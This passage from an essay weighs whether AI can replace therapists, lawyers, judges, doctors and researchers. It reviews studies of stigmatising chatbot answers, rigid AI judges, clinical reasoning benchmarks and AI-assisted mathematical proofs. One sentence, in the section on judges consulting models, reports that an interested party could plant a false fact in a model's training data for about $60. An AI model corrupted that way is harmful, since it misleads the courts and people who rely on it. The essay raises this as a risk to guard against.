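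The researchers also gave the models short descriptions of people with mental illnesses and asked, for example, whether the models would work closely with the person described. GPT-4o gave stigmatising answers 38 per cent of the time and the largest Llama model 75 per cent. Such answers may not predict how a model treats a patient, and the test of dangerous symptoms used only ten prompts. The models are also old now, so current ones may do much better.

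Moore and colleagues also think a therapeutic alliance needs a partner with an identity and something at stake, an objection that improving the models would not resolve. Opening up to software feels easier because nobody is listening, so the patient never practises being vulnerable with another person. This objection is strong when the patient's difficulty is with other people, but weak when he wants help with insomnia. Even someone who is afraid of people might use AI to plan exercises that he then does with others.

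### Duties that only a person can owe

Gavazzi (2025) argues in *Why Artificial Intelligence Will Not Replace Human Psychologists* that a therapist owes patients fidelity, which means keeping commitments and putting patients' interests first. A licensing board can discipline a psychologist who fails to do this, but it cannot fine or retrain a chatbot. Merbis, a reader commenting on the article, replied that part of this reasoning is circular, because people wrote the licensing rules for humans and so the rules cannot be evidence that only a human is suitable.

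A better argument is that a chatbot can't make a promise in the way a person can. A doctor who promises a dying patient that she will stay until his family arrives gives up her evening, and deserves blame if she leaves. A company can keep a chatbot available all night, perhaps more reliably, but the chatbot gives up nothing by being there. That may not matter if the patient wants information or distraction, but if he wants someone to have chosen to stay with him, improving the software won't provide that.

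Few decisions depend on this kind of commitment. One way to identify them is to ask what would be lost if the same correct answer came from a stranger the patient would never meet. For a lisinopril renewal, usually nothing would be lost. But a patient deciding whether to stop cancer treatment may have no correct answer until she works out what matters to her, and she may only be able to do that with someone she trusts. She might still find it easier to think aloud with software first, and the person she trusts may be her sister rather than her doctor.

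A lawyer's duty of loyalty is more concrete. She must not represent both sides of a dispute or use a client's secrets against him. One chatbot can advise both spouses in the same divorce, and its maker may owe loyalty to neither. Bradley Heppner's lawyers had to keep his defence plans confidential, but the company whose chatbot he used did not. Someone must be bound by these duties, but it could be the company behind an AI adviser rather than a human lawyer. A state could require such companies to keep each client's information separate and confidential.

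Lawyers can also lend their clients credibility. Suppose two divorce lawyers negotiate with each other every month. One assures the other that her client has disclosed every bank account, and he believes her because she would lose his trust in all their later cases if she lied. His client saves the $8,000 that a search for hidden accounts would have cost, and her client gets a quicker settlement. An AI negotiator could build a record over thousands of cases, but its owner could change the system or its instructions overnight, so the other side would need to know that both were still the same.

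Familiarity between opposing lawyers can also hurt a client. A lawyer who will need her opponent's goodwill in later cases may not press him as hard in this one, and her client is unlikely to notice.

### Would people accept an AI judge?

The losing side has to be able to accept a judge's decision as fair. *Perceptions of Justice By Algorithms*, an early set of experiments, found that people trusted an algorithmic judge less than a human one and were much less willing to bring a case to it. Watamura asked Japanese participants about 46 legal disputes and found a strong preference for human judges in conflicts over personal relationships, as opposed to institutional or procedural matters.

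Some distrust of AI judges may be fixable. *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, 2022) found that a hearing and clearer reasons made an AI judge seem fairer. The gap in perceived fairness between human and AI judges had more to do with beliefs about accuracy and thoroughness than with whether people could have their say. Evidence that an AI judge was accurate and thorough might therefore persuade some people to trust it.

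Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, asked 7,651 participants about sentencing, bail and arbitration decisions. Participants saw an algorithm's decisions as less fair than a human's, but overall the gap disappeared if a human reviewed the algorithm's recommendation and had the final say. This worked even when the human barely looked at the case, although in some groups the gap only narrowed. The result is worrying because a judge who signs an algorithm's recommended sentence after a glance could satisfy the public while protecting the defendant no better than the algorithm alone. Cigna's batches of signed denials show that a signature can involve little review. A court therefore can't use surveys of perceived fairness to determine whether its procedure is fair.

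Adding a human does not always reassure people. Participants in the study by Reis and colleagues rated advice from a doctor working with AI no higher than advice from AI alone. In *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence*, a survey experiment, 1,276 adults saw doctors as less trustworthy if they used AI, even only for administration. People may expect a doctor to do her own thinking but see a judge mainly as the person responsible for the ruling, though these experiments did not test that explanation.

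Most of this research relies on onlookers' answers about imaginary cases. People with real money at stake have begun to face the choice, because the American Arbitration Association now offers an AI arbitrator for construction disputes argued entirely in writing. A human arbitrator reviews each result. The association advertises cost savings of 35 to 45 per cent, but Quinn Emanuel (2026), a law firm, reports that the system had issued no award by March 2026, partly because both sides have to agree to use it. That could reflect distrust of the system or the general difficulty of getting opposing parties to agree.

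Even if everyone considered an AI judge fair, someone might still object that only a fellow citizen, who lives under the same laws, has the standing to send another to prison. This objection is strongest in criminal sentencing and has little force in a dispute over an unpaid invoice, where both sides mainly want a correct answer soon and can agree in advance to accept it.

### Familiarity, shame and misplaced trust

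Trust in AI may grow as people get used to it. If so, today's preference for humans is a poor basis for a permanent rule. But familiarity has not removed the preference yet. In the Swedish trial, 83 per cent of patients already used AI, but 49 per cent would have chosen a human to write their feedback and only 13 per cent an AI. Most of the rest had no preference. The patients may have known AI mainly from other uses, so experience of AI therapy could still change their minds.

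Trust that comes from familiarity may also be undeserved. If a chatbot gives dangerous advice in one conversation out of 100, a user has a 61 per cent chance of receiving none in 50 conversations. She would reasonably feel that it had never given her bad advice. A patient can misjudge a doctor in the same way, which is one reason for licensing boards to collect complaints from all of a doctor's patients.

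Some people would rather confide in a machine. Nicholas Jacobson, who led the Therabot research, thought users felt comfortable because a bot "won't judge them", according to Dartmouth. *Artificial intelligence vs. human expert* also mentions findings that patients may disclose more when they know they are talking to software. This could make care safer. A man too ashamed to tell his doctor how much he drinks might tell a chatbot, and so avoid a drug that is dangerous with alcohol. But he may confide in the chatbot because he thinks nobody will read his answers. If staff monitor conversations, the service has to tell him so, and he may then stop being honest. Without monitoring, there may be nobody to help him in a crisis.

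Trusting a professional can also be a mistake. Research cited by Erlei documents experts cheating or overcharging customers in medicine, financial advice and repairs. Even an honest lawyer can have incentives that conflict with her client's interests. Suppose she takes a third of whatever her client wins, and the other side offers $60,000. Going to trial would bring in $90,000 on average but take her another 200 hours. The client would gain $20,000 on average after her fee by refusing the offer, but the lawyer would gain only $10,000, or $50 an hour, so she has a reason to recommend settling. If the client settles, he will never learn what a trial would have brought, so her reputation is unlikely to suffer. A company that sells legal software for a flat fee doesn't have this reason to recommend settling, although it may have others.

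For many people, the alternative to a chatbot is no care at all. Moore and colleagues cite research showing that only 48 per cent of Americans who need mental health care receive it. For the rest, the Therabot trial was right to compare the chatbot with a waiting list, because that is close to what they have now. They would need the version that clinicians supervise. The trial's users exchanged roughly 26,000 messages with Therabot over about 620 hours. A clinician who spent 20 seconds reading each message would need about 145 hours, so the same clinical time could reach about four times as many people as conventional therapy.

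## What happens when no rule covers the case?

A town bans vehicles from its park. The ban plainly covers cars, but does it cover bicycles, roller skates or a child's electric toy car? The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart used this example to explain open texture, which means that a rule's words do not settle every new case. In *The Concept of Law* (1961), he argued that every general rule has a core of clear cases and a fringe of doubtful ones. Better drafting cannot remove the fringe, because nobody can foresee everything people will bring to a park. Hart thought that when a doubtful case reaches court, the judge has to choose, and that her choice makes a little new law.

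Ronald Dworkin replied to Hart that the law contains principles as well as rules, and that principles still apply when no rule covers the case. One of his examples was Riggs v. Palmer, an 1889 case about a young man who had murdered his grandfather and stood to inherit under the will. New York's statute on wills made no exception for murderers, but the court refused him the inheritance on the principle that nobody should profit from his own wrong. Dworkin concluded that even hard cases have a right answer, the one that best fits and justifies the law as a whole, though able lawyers may never agree on what it is.

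If Dworkin is right that a hard case is a very difficult question, software might one day answer it better than a judge. Hart thought the judge in such a case makes a choice that the law has left open. If so, software would need the authority to make that choice, which skill at answering questions does not give anyone.

Doctors face similar cases. For example, a man with an irregular heartbeat may recently have had a bleed in the brain. A blood thinner would lower his risk of a stroke from a clot but raise his risk of another bleed. Experts usually write guidelines for one disease at a time, so his doctor may find one that favours the drug, another that warns against it, and nothing on which to follow. Sometimes the medical facts are clear but people disagree about what treatment should achieve. Li describes a 72-year-old with advanced lung cancer and two other illnesses, whose family disagrees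 about whether to fight the disease or concentrate on comfort.

### Unwritten rules, new facts and disputed values

"No rule covers the case" can mean three different things, and AI copes with them unequally well.

| What is missing | In medicine | In law | What would supply it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A written version of what experts already do | A nurse can tell that a patient is getting worse before the monitors show it | Local lawyers know roughly what a court will award for a broken wrist | Many examples of experts' decisions |
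| Experience of facts like these | A patient needs two new drugs that nobody has tested together | A statute from 1890 may or may not cover electric scooters | Research, or reasoning from similar cases |
| Agreement about what matters | Four more months of life would mean four months of nausea | A law forbids "unjustified" differences in lending and does not define the word | A decision by someone entitled to make it |

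Programmers built expert systems, the medical AI of the 1970s and 1980s, by interviewing specialists and turning their answers into if-then rules. MYCIN, which Stanford researchers built to recommend antibiotics, had several hundred. Programmers could not write a rule for knowledge that a specialist could not explain, which seriously limited these systems. A modern model learns from examples, so it can pick up a pattern that nobody has put into words, as a trainee does on the ward. It still cannot learn from what nobody recorded, such as a change in a patient's colour that the nurse saw but did not write down.

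Past cases help with new facts only as far as the new case resembles them in the ways that matter. They help least when values are in dispute. For example, a model might learn that 70 per cent of similar patients chose chemotherapy, but a new patient may be one of those who would not.

Risk scores for criminal defendants show why better data cannot settle a dispute about values. Suppose a tool assesses 1,000 younger defendants, of whom 500 will reoffend, and 1,000 older ones, of whom 200 will. In both groups it flags 60 per cent of those who will reoffend, and 60 per cent of the people it flags do reoffend. It therefore flags 500 younger defendants, 200 of them wrongly, and 200 older ones, 80 of them wrongly. The tool seems fair because flagged defendants in both groups are equally likely to reoffend. But it also seems unfair, because it wrongly flags 40 per cent of the younger defendants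 who will not reoffend and only 10 per cent of the older ones.

Li cites two 2017 proofs that no imperfect tool can satisfy both definitions of fairness when the groups reoffend at different rates. More accurate predictions would reduce false flags, but as long as some remained, someone would have to decide which definition mattered more.

### Does writing knowledge down destroy it?

Li's paper, from May 2026, argues that some tasks will resist automation however good the models become, even though people do them entirely on computers. It lists five properties that make a task resistant:

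- Irreversible consequences, which bring in the arguments about option value.
- Relationships, where the difficulty lies in handling trust and feelings between people.
- Open texture, where the norms are vague or people dispute them.
- Opponents who adapt to whatever the system does, as spammers do to filters.
- Personal responsibility, where a particular human has to answer for the result.

Tasks with three or more of these properties are supposed to resist replacement by AI the longest. Planning end-of-life care has four. Li wants humans to do these tasks with AI support, and thinks that having them review an AI's finished recommendation is no substitute.

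The list is a useful guide to where mistakes would be serious, but a weaker guide to what AI cannot do. Vague norms and cunning opponents make work hard for humans too. Li's example of personal responsibility is signing a routine tax return, which Li calls computationally trivial. The law requires someone to sign under penalty of perjury, and would still require it if software prepared every return perfectly.

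Li makes a bolder claim about metis, a Greek word for practical know-how. Some of it is familiarity with a particular system, such as an engineer's feel for one company's computers, and Li accepts that AI can gradually learn this. But Li claims that other know-how is "destroyed by the act of formalization itself". For example, an oncologist talking to a patient has to find out what "quality of life" means to him when he has never put it into words, and whether his daughter wants aggressive treatment because he does or because she is grieving. Li argues that these answers do not exist before the conversation, because the patient forms them as he talks and the doctor's questions influence what he concludes.

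That is a believable account of how people make such decisions, but it doesn't show that writing the result down destroys the knowledge. The oncologist might note that the patient wants to be at home for his granddaughter's wedding in June, even if that means stopping treatment. A night doctor who has never met him can act on that note. She has lost something by missing the conversation, but if the knowledge had disappeared, no doctor could take over another's patient.

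AI also does not have to formalise the patient's wishes before it starts. Li assumes that AI needs precise working definitions, which was true of MYCIN. A language model can generate questions about what the patient means and respond to his answers. Li also relies on Ludwig Wittgenstein's view that a community's practice, not a rule's wording, determines how the rule applies to a new case. On this view, a model trained on an enormous record of that practice seems better placed to handle new cases than the rule-following software to which Li's argument applies.

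One of Li's examples supports this. Oncologists rejected up to half of the treatment recommendations from IBM's Watson for Oncology because it had not accounted for patients' other illnesses, their preferences, or which drugs the hospital could get. Someone could have entered most of this information into the software.

Li reports no experiment, and the claim is hard to refute as it stands, because whenever AI masters a task, the claim's defenders can reply that the know-how must have been the kind AI can absorb. A fair test would randomly assign patients facing a choice about cancer treatment to discuss it with either a trained clinician or an AI. Researchers could then record how many patients still endorsed their choice a month later, and how accurately relatives could describe what the patients wanted. If patients did as well with the AI, that would seriously weaken Li's claim about knowledge,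 but it would not affect the claim about personal responsibility.

### AI judges follow the rules too closely

The closest thing to such a test in law compares AI with judges. *Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2025) used OpenAI's GPT-4o to repeat an experiment previously run with 31 US federal judges. Each participant decided a simulated appeal in a war crimes case. The researchers varied whether the defendant seemed sympathetic and whether precedent supported the lower court's decision. GPT-4o was strongly influenced by precedent but not by sympathy, the opposite of the judges. Law students had behaved like GPT-4o. Prompting the model to act more like a human judge did not change its behavior.

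A 2026 follow-up tested newer models, including GPT-5, on a dispute over which state's law applied. The human judges reached inconsistent results and sometimes got the facts or the law wrong, while the AI models applied the rules consistently and without mistakes, according to the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* The judges also departed from the law more often when it was a flexible standard than when it was a firm rule, while GPT followed it in both cases.

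An unattractive defendant with a strong legal argument has good reason to prefer the AI. Eric Posner, who ran both experiments with Shivam Saran, is less impressed. He asks whether anyone would want law students as judges, and argues that experienced judges weigh things that the rules leave out. Riggs v. Palmer supports his argument, since a judge who looked only at the statute on wills would have let the murderer inherit. But departing from the rules is not always wise, because a judge may be swayed by a defendant's charm and attribute the decision to experience.

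*Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence* (Katz and Zamir, 2026) reports six experiments on this conflict between rules and fairness, with about 50,000 decisions. They compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with lay people and legal professionals, including judges. The humans balanced law and justice. The models mostly ignored justice when told to follow the law, and disregarded the law when told to do justice. Asking the models to give reasons barely helped. They became somewhat less rigid when asked to predict what a judge would decide, so they may have information about how judges behave that they don't fully use when making their own decisions.

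All of these experiments show what AI does when a rule conflicts with sympathy or fairness. They show much less about cases where it is unclear how the rule applies. Federal appeals judge Kevin Newsom faced such a case when he had to consider whether installing an in-ground trampoline was "landscaping" under an insurance policy. He asked an AI model and said openly that its answer had helped, although the court decided the case on other grounds.

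A model is a reasonable way to learn how people use a word, but someone with a stake in the answer, such as an insurer with thousands of policies, might be able to corrupt the model. A speaker at a panel that Harvard Law School reported on cited work by Google researchers suggesting that planting a false fact in a model's training data could cost as little as $60.

The US Supreme Court mostly takes cases that have divided other judges, so predicting its decisions tests a model on hard cases. *Predicting the Court* (Stillwell and Harrington, 2026) tested GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 on every case argued in the 2025 term. The models predicted some aspects of the decisions surprisingly well, but the usual measures overstated their performance. For example, the Court reverses most of the decisions it reviews, so a model can score respectably by always guessing "reverse".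 Accurate prediction also wouldn't show whether the Court had decided correctly.

Katz and Zamir found that models vary much less than humans from one answer to the next. This is usually good, since a person's freedom should not depend on which judge is on duty. But it can also make an open legal question look settled. If 100 judges split 55 to 45, everyone can see that the law is unsettled, and a higher court has a reason to step in. That signal would be lost if a model decided all 100 cases the same way.

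### How doctors and AI reason under uncertainty

Medical schools use script concordance tests to assess judgment in unclear cases. Students read about a patient and a possible diagnosis, then learn one new fact and rate how much more or less likely it makes the diagnosis. *Accuracy of script concordance tests in fourth-year medical students* explains that the uncertainty may come from missing information or from the lack of any evidence-based recommendation. There is no official answer, so examiners score students against a panel of experts. If six of ten experts say that a long flight makes a blood clot slightly more likely, three say much more likely and one says it changes nothing, a student typically earns one point for the first answer, half a point for the second and a sixth of a point for the third.

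McCoy and colleagues gave 750 such questions to ten language models and compared their scores with those of 1,070 medical students, 193 trainee doctors and 300 senior doctors. PcMED Project's *Do LLMs Reason as Well as Attending Physicians?* reports that OpenAI's o3 scored highest, at 68 per cent, followed by GPT-4o at 64. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview scored 52. The better models matched or beat students on several exams but scored below senior doctors. Models that reason step by step were especially prone to extreme answers, treating a new fact as decisive when it should have changed little or nothing.

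Like other scores based on agreement with experts, these would underrate an AI that judged better than the experts. The overconfidence is still worrying, because it would lead a system to escalate too few cases.

Mass General Brigham's *AI Remains Lacking in Clinical Reasoning Abilities* (2026) describes a test of 21 models, including GPT-5 and Grok 4, on 29 cases that unfolded in stages. Given all the information, every model named the right disease more than 90 per cent of the time. Asked at the start of a case to list what might be wrong, they failed more than 80 per cent of the time. However, Peter Attia MD notes that an answer with any error counted as a failure, and that accuracy at this stage was around 75 per cent. If a good list requires six separate judgments, a model that gets each right 75 per cent of the time will get all six right only 18 per cent of the time. Newer models generally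 did better than older ones.

A scoring method can also be too generous. In one of six experiments by Brodeur and colleagues, published in Science, AI scored 89 per cent for managing cases and doctors scored 34 per cent. The blogger allenlimd objects in *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks* that the marking scheme gave points for 22 items and took none away for unnecessary or wrong tests, so a long list would beat a short, sensible plan.

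The same difficulty affects tests of current models. *Large language models for complex decision-making in colorectal cancer with peritoneal metastases*, from October 2026, tested ten models on cancers that had spread to the lining of the abdomen. Of their answers, 56 per cent fully matched the reference answer. This fell to 46 per cent when answers also lost marks for omitting details that the prompt had not clearly asked for. None of the ten was reliably better than the others. Where doctors have no agreed rule, researchers have no agreed answer key, so a model's score may depend as much on how its answers are marked as on the model itself.

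### Familiar questions with a twist

Some researchers avoid the marking problem by changing a question with a known answer to see whether the model's answer reflects the change. In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025), Bedi, Jiang and colleagues replaced the correct option in 68 medical exam questions with "None of the other answers". Accuracy fell by 9 percentage points for DeepSeek-R1 and 16 for o3-mini, which both reason before answering, and by 26 to 38 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3. No doctors took the test, and people may also find it harder to reject four plausible answers than to recognise a correct one. *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* (2026) also found a substantial fall for all but one model when no listed answer was right.

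*Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* (Kim, Podlasek and colleagues, 2025) compared language models with doctors on 100 questions in which a familiar pattern leads to a wrong answer. In one, a patient on a blood thinner seems drowsy, which suggests a bleed in the brain, but he is also described as having no brain. GPT-4o still answered that a bleed was possible. When asked about an odd blood pressure reading from an amputated limb, o1 suggested measuring blood pressure on the forehead. Five doctors averaged 66 per cent, and the best model, DeepSeek-R1, scored 52. The researchers designed the questions to mislead language models, so the gap exaggerates the difference on ordinary patients, and the models date from around the end of 2024.

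A larger test, *MedEinst* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), used more realistic changes and newer models. It has 5,383 pairs of almost identical cases, in which a few decisive details differ and change the right diagnosis. GPT-5 diagnosed 54 per cent of the original cases correctly, but in 52 per cent of those pairs it wrongly gave the same diagnosis for the altered case. The figure was 61 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 43 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5, about the same as for some much smaller models.

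The weakness seems to be partly fixable. Chen and colleagues made one small model check the evidence for and against each possible disease and learn from practice cases. It then repeated the old diagnosis 34 per cent of the time, down from 43 per cent. However, AI wrote the altered cases, and no doctors attempted them for comparison.

These tests are good evidence that some models have relied on familiar patterns when the facts had changed. The weakness may not be permanent, and doctors may share it, since psychologists first described this kind of fixation in people. Newer models resist some of the traps better, but GPT-5's result on *MedEinst* is a reason not to assume that a generally stronger model will. Every altered question had a right answer that ordinary medical knowledge could supply, so passing them all would show that an AI could handle new facts, but not that it should choose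 between values.

### Who may make a new rule?

Even if an AI decided the scooter case wisely and most lawyers agreed with its reasons, someone could still object to its decision becoming the rule. A court's ruling can bind people who had no part in the case. They accept this partly because the public can change the procedure under which judges hold office, and because a legislature can replace a rule it dislikes. The objection is serious on Hart's view, since a court in such a case is making law. Dworkin's view is more favorable to AI, because a system that reliably found the right answer would not be making law. But nobody could confirm that it was reliable on questions where lawyers disagree about the right answer.

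Posner objects that an AI's stated reasons may not be what produced its decision. But he thinks human judges have the same fault, because their published opinions often don't reflect how they really decide. He also thinks AI has learned only this "official story". His better argument is about cases so close that they could go either way. In those, he said, "I want a human to flip the coin so we can argue about it." People can question a judge's choice, campaign against it and appoint someone different next time.

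The objection is much weaker when a decision binds only people who have agreed to it. *We Built Judge.AI. And You Should Buy It* (Gandall, Kieffaber and McLaren, 2025) says that its AI arbitrator performs as well as human ones and reduces the price of resolving a dispute from $100,000 to $10,000. The writers are selling the product, so that comparison needs independent evidence. If two companies understand the product and want it to interpret a vague clause in their contract, they are not imposing a rule on anyone else. An employee or customer who accepted the same arbitrator in the small print has given much less meaningful consent.

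When no rule covers a case, someone may still be choosing a rule without realising it. Lawyers have long disputed whether a contract is a promise that people ought to keep or merely a choice between performing and paying compensation. John Rizner, who works for the legal software company Filevine, argues that choosing a language model has itself become a legal judgment in this dispute. A firm that chooses a model for its price may also be choosing a theory of contract.

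In medicine, the patient is usually entitled to settle a dispute about values. Keeping a doctor in charge does not by itself protect that right, because a doctor can impose her own values on the lung cancer patient as easily as software can. If he is able to decide, an AI may help him think, but neither it nor the oncologist should decide for him. If he is unable to, the decision passes to his legal representative, and perhaps to a court if his family remains divided. A system that recognises a conflict of values should therefore refer the decision to the person with the right to make it, who will often not be the nearest clinician.

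Some choices, such as who gets the last bed in intensive care, affect many patients. A thousand doctors using their own judgment about very old patients don't create a general policy, but one model that refuses every such patient a bed does, even if nobody voted for the policy or wrote it down. A hospital could have the AI propose a rule and show how it would have affected past patients. A committee that the public can question could then adopt or change the rule, and software could apply it that night.

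People without a professional to help them cannot always wait for a committee or a court to settle the rule. If the owner of an electric scooter is fined under the 1890 statute and cannot afford a lawyer, an AI can tell her that the law is unsettled, give her the best argument on each side and help her draft an appeal. The appeal puts her argument before someone with the authority to decide it, so the AI does not have to make the rule.

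## Does novel research still need human researchers?

A doctor or judge facing a case that no rule covers can reason from similar ones. Researchers often have no method to follow, and people long expected that machines would remain unable to do such work. In 1843 Ada Lovelace wrote that Charles Babbage's planned mechanical computer had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and could do only what people knew how to order it to do. Mathematicians need no licence, but if Lovelace's claim were still true, it would be a strong reason to keep AI out of doctors' and lawyers' most unusual cases.

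Recent versions of the claim were more cautious. In March 2026 the mathematician Terence Tao said that mathematicians prize problems like the Riemann hypothesis because solving one should take a new type of mathematics or a connection that nobody had noticed (interview quoted in Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*). Some forecasters expected the hypothesis to remain unsolved until 2035, and in October Tao suggested that humans and AI together might settle it by 2050, according to Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI* (2026). Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved it with the company's model Claude in November. A month earlier, AI had refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a central assumption of theoretical computer science and another problem for which nobody had a method.

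### An algorithm found without human input

Suppose a machine has 30 switches and a list of conditions. Each condition names three switch positions and requires at least one of them, such as "switch 4 is on, or switch 9 is off, or switch 17 is on". The problem called 3-SAT is to decide whether any setting of the switches meets every condition. Trying every setting takes about a billion attempts for 30 switches and about a trillion for 40. Cleverer algorithms needed far fewer steps, but in the worst cases every known one still multiplied the work by some fixed factor for each extra switch. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed that no algorithm could avoid this, and hundreds of later results about the difficulty of other problems assumed they were right.

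They were wrong. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives an algorithm that avoids the fixed factor. In its title, n is the number of switches, and o(n) is an exponent that becomes an ever smaller fraction of n as n grows, so the average factor per switch approaches 1. An internal Claude model found the core of the algorithm on 16 October with no human input, writing 14 million tokens (short pieces of text) in the process. Anthropic's researchers then worked with Claude to improve the presentation. OpenAI's model independently refuted the hypothesis.

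The algorithm has no practical use yet. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) estimates that algorithms of this kind cannot beat the best earlier ones on general problems with fewer than about 2^6000 switches. That number has about 1,800 digits, while the number of atoms in the observable universe has about 80.

Other researchers worked out how the refutation affected results that had relied on the hypothesis. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) showed that many survive almost unchanged under a weaker conjecture from 1990. One form of that conjecture rules out algorithms whose exponent is as small as n^0.99. The new algorithm does not contradict it, because its exponent is larger than that once n is big enough. The study of crossover points also reported that the refutation disproves another published hypothesis, which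 neither company's paper had mentioned. Useful work therefore remained after the AI had found the answer, though AI may well be able to do that work too.

### The Riemann hypothesis

Prime numbers, which can be divided only by 1 and themselves, become rarer as numbers get larger. About 25 per cent of the numbers up to 100 are prime, but only 7.8 per cent of those up to a million. Mathematicians have a formula for estimating how many primes there are below a given number. Below a trillion there are about 37.6 billion, and the estimate is off by only about 38,000. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann proposed that all the important zeros of a certain function lie on a single line. If he was right, the error in the estimate never grows much faster than the square root of the number, which for a trillion is a million.

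Alpöge started from Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof of a comparable result in an easier field. Stepanov had used a calculus technique that does not work for whole numbers. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge replaced it with a chain of transformations, and Claude worked out how long the chain had to be. Alpöge wrote that Claude "far outpaced me" near the end, and that his own account of Claude's part "might make zero sense".

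Marcus (2026) argues in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!* that current AI could not have done this without months of guidance from an exceptional mathematician. An attempt in August partly supports this. An Anthropic employee who was not a mathematician asked Claude to "take a real stab" at the hypothesis and left the mathematics to the model. Claude tried 650 ideas without success, then spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 subagents (copies working on parts of the task). It improved a related result but did not prove the hypothesis. However, Anthropic's models may have improved by November, and the 3-SAT algorithm needed no expert guide. Human guidance evidently helped with one famous problem, but that doesn't show that original work requires it.

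A new combination of known ideas can be a discovery, so the more basic objection that AI only recombines what people already know doesn't rule out novel research by AI. Tao had listed a new connection between separate areas as one of the two things a proof of the hypothesis might need. According to Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge* (2026), Jonathan Keating of Oxford recognised many familiar ideas in OpenAI's October proof of a weaker version of the hypothesis, but the November proof looked quite different to him at first glance.

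### Finding an answer and checking it

Alpöge did not publish a readable proof. He released 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language in which a computer can check that every step of a proof follows by fixed logical rules. A day later, the people who maintain Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified that the proof was correct. Their statement, reproduced in IT之家's *Anthropic 数学家 AI 攻克黎曼猜想？* (2026), describes four checks:

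- Experts had vetted Mathlib's wording of the hypothesis.
- Dozens of people compiled the code and got the same output.
- Two independent tools confirmed that the code proved exactly that wording.
- Several proof-checking programs, some written by outsiders in other programming languages, accepted every step.

The first check needs people who know what the hypothesis means, because Lean cannot check whether a theorem is the one mathematicians care about. The other checks do not require anyone to understand the proof, so the community could establish in a day that the hypothesis is true, even though Alpöge himself had not mastered the whole argument.

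Lovelace's claim was about having no recipe for finding an answer. We can learn much less from AI's success in mathematics about a different problem, which is having no reliable way to check an answer. A wrong idea in mathematics wastes some computing time, so a model can try thousands and keep the one that passes. Suppose one in 1,000 of an AI's ideas is right. Finding a right one would take about 1,000 checks on average, which would cost about $10,000 at $10 per check but require about 70,000 patients if each check were a 70-patient trial.

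| New work | What checks it | How long the check takes | What a wrong idea can cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A proof written in Lean | Software | Hours or days | Computing time |
| A drug | Trials in people | Years | Money and patients' health |
| A legal theory | Courts, which may disagree | Years or decades | A client's case |

Courts both check legal theories and make them law by accepting them. In 1890 the Boston lawyers Samuel Warren and Louis Brandeis argued that American law protected a right to privacy. New York's highest court rejected that right in 1902, when Abigail Roberson sued over a flour company's use of her picture on posters without her permission. Three years later Georgia's highest court recognised it for a man whose photograph had appeared in an insurance advertisement. An AI might write an article as good as Warren and Brandeis's, but no test could have shown Roberson beforehand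 whether her judges would accept the argument.

### Work that only a person can grade

Much everyday research has no known answer to check against, though its mistakes are less serious than those behind a failed drug. Suppose a charity wants to know why fewer people are using its food bank. An AI can suggest ten explanations and write a report on the one it rates highest, but no program can confirm that it chose well.

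An AI that produces good ideas may still choose the wrong one. Suppose the right explanation is among the ten 90 per cent of the time. If the AI then recognises it half the time, the charity gets the right answer in 45 per cent of cases. A researcher who recognises it 80 per cent of the time raises that to 72 per cent. Even if the AI always included the right explanation, it would choose correctly only 50 per cent of the time. If the AI were the better judge, the charity should let it choose. But the Riemann proof is weak evidence that it would be, because in mathematics Lean can reject a model's mistakes.

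Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about the dangers of AI, expects the methods behind that proof to make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*). His prediction does not cover research that can't be tested so definitely. *Understanding AI* raises the possibility that AI can solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. The charity could test whether an AI can do its research unaided by asking experienced researchers to grade reports by the AI and by people, without telling them which are which.

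### From an AI's idea to a patient's lungs

Idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis scars the lungs and often kills within a few years of diagnosis. The company Insilico Medicine used AI to search for a protein that drives the scarring, and chose TNIK. It then used a second AI system to design molecules that might block it. Going from the target to a candidate drug, now called rentosertib, took only about 18 months. In its first safety trial, the company gave 78 healthy volunteers either the drug or a placebo.

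A trial published in Nature Medicine in 2025 tested rentosertib, a drug discovered with the help of AI, in 71 patients in China for 12 weeks. The 18 patients on the highest dose could breathe out an average of 98 millilitres more air at the end than at the start, while the 17 on placebo lost an average of 20 millilitres. The most common reasons for stopping treatment were liver problems and diarrhoea. The results are promising, but the trial was too small and short to show whether the drug helps patients live longer. About nine in ten drugs that enter human trials never win approval.

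AI could assist with every stage of such a project, but trial rules reserve most of the decisions to people. The details vary between countries:

| Stage | What AI can do | Who has to approve |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the target and molecule | Propose both | The company's scientists, by custom rather than law |
| Animal tests | Predict which molecules are toxic | A committee on animal research |
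| First dose in a person | Draft the plan and estimate a dose | The regulator and an ethics committee |
| Joining the trial | Explain the risks and answer questions | Each participant, whose consent a qualified person must obtain |
| Treatment during the trial | Flag a worrying blood test | The doctor responsible for the participants |
| Continuing or stopping | Analyse the results so far | The company, often advised by an independent committee. The regulator can also stop the trial |
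| Sale | Prepare the application | The regulator |

Consent is the part of a clinical trial that better software could least replace. An AI may explain the risk of liver damage more clearly and patiently than a busy doctor, but the patient still has to decide whether to take that risk, and she can leave the trial at any time.

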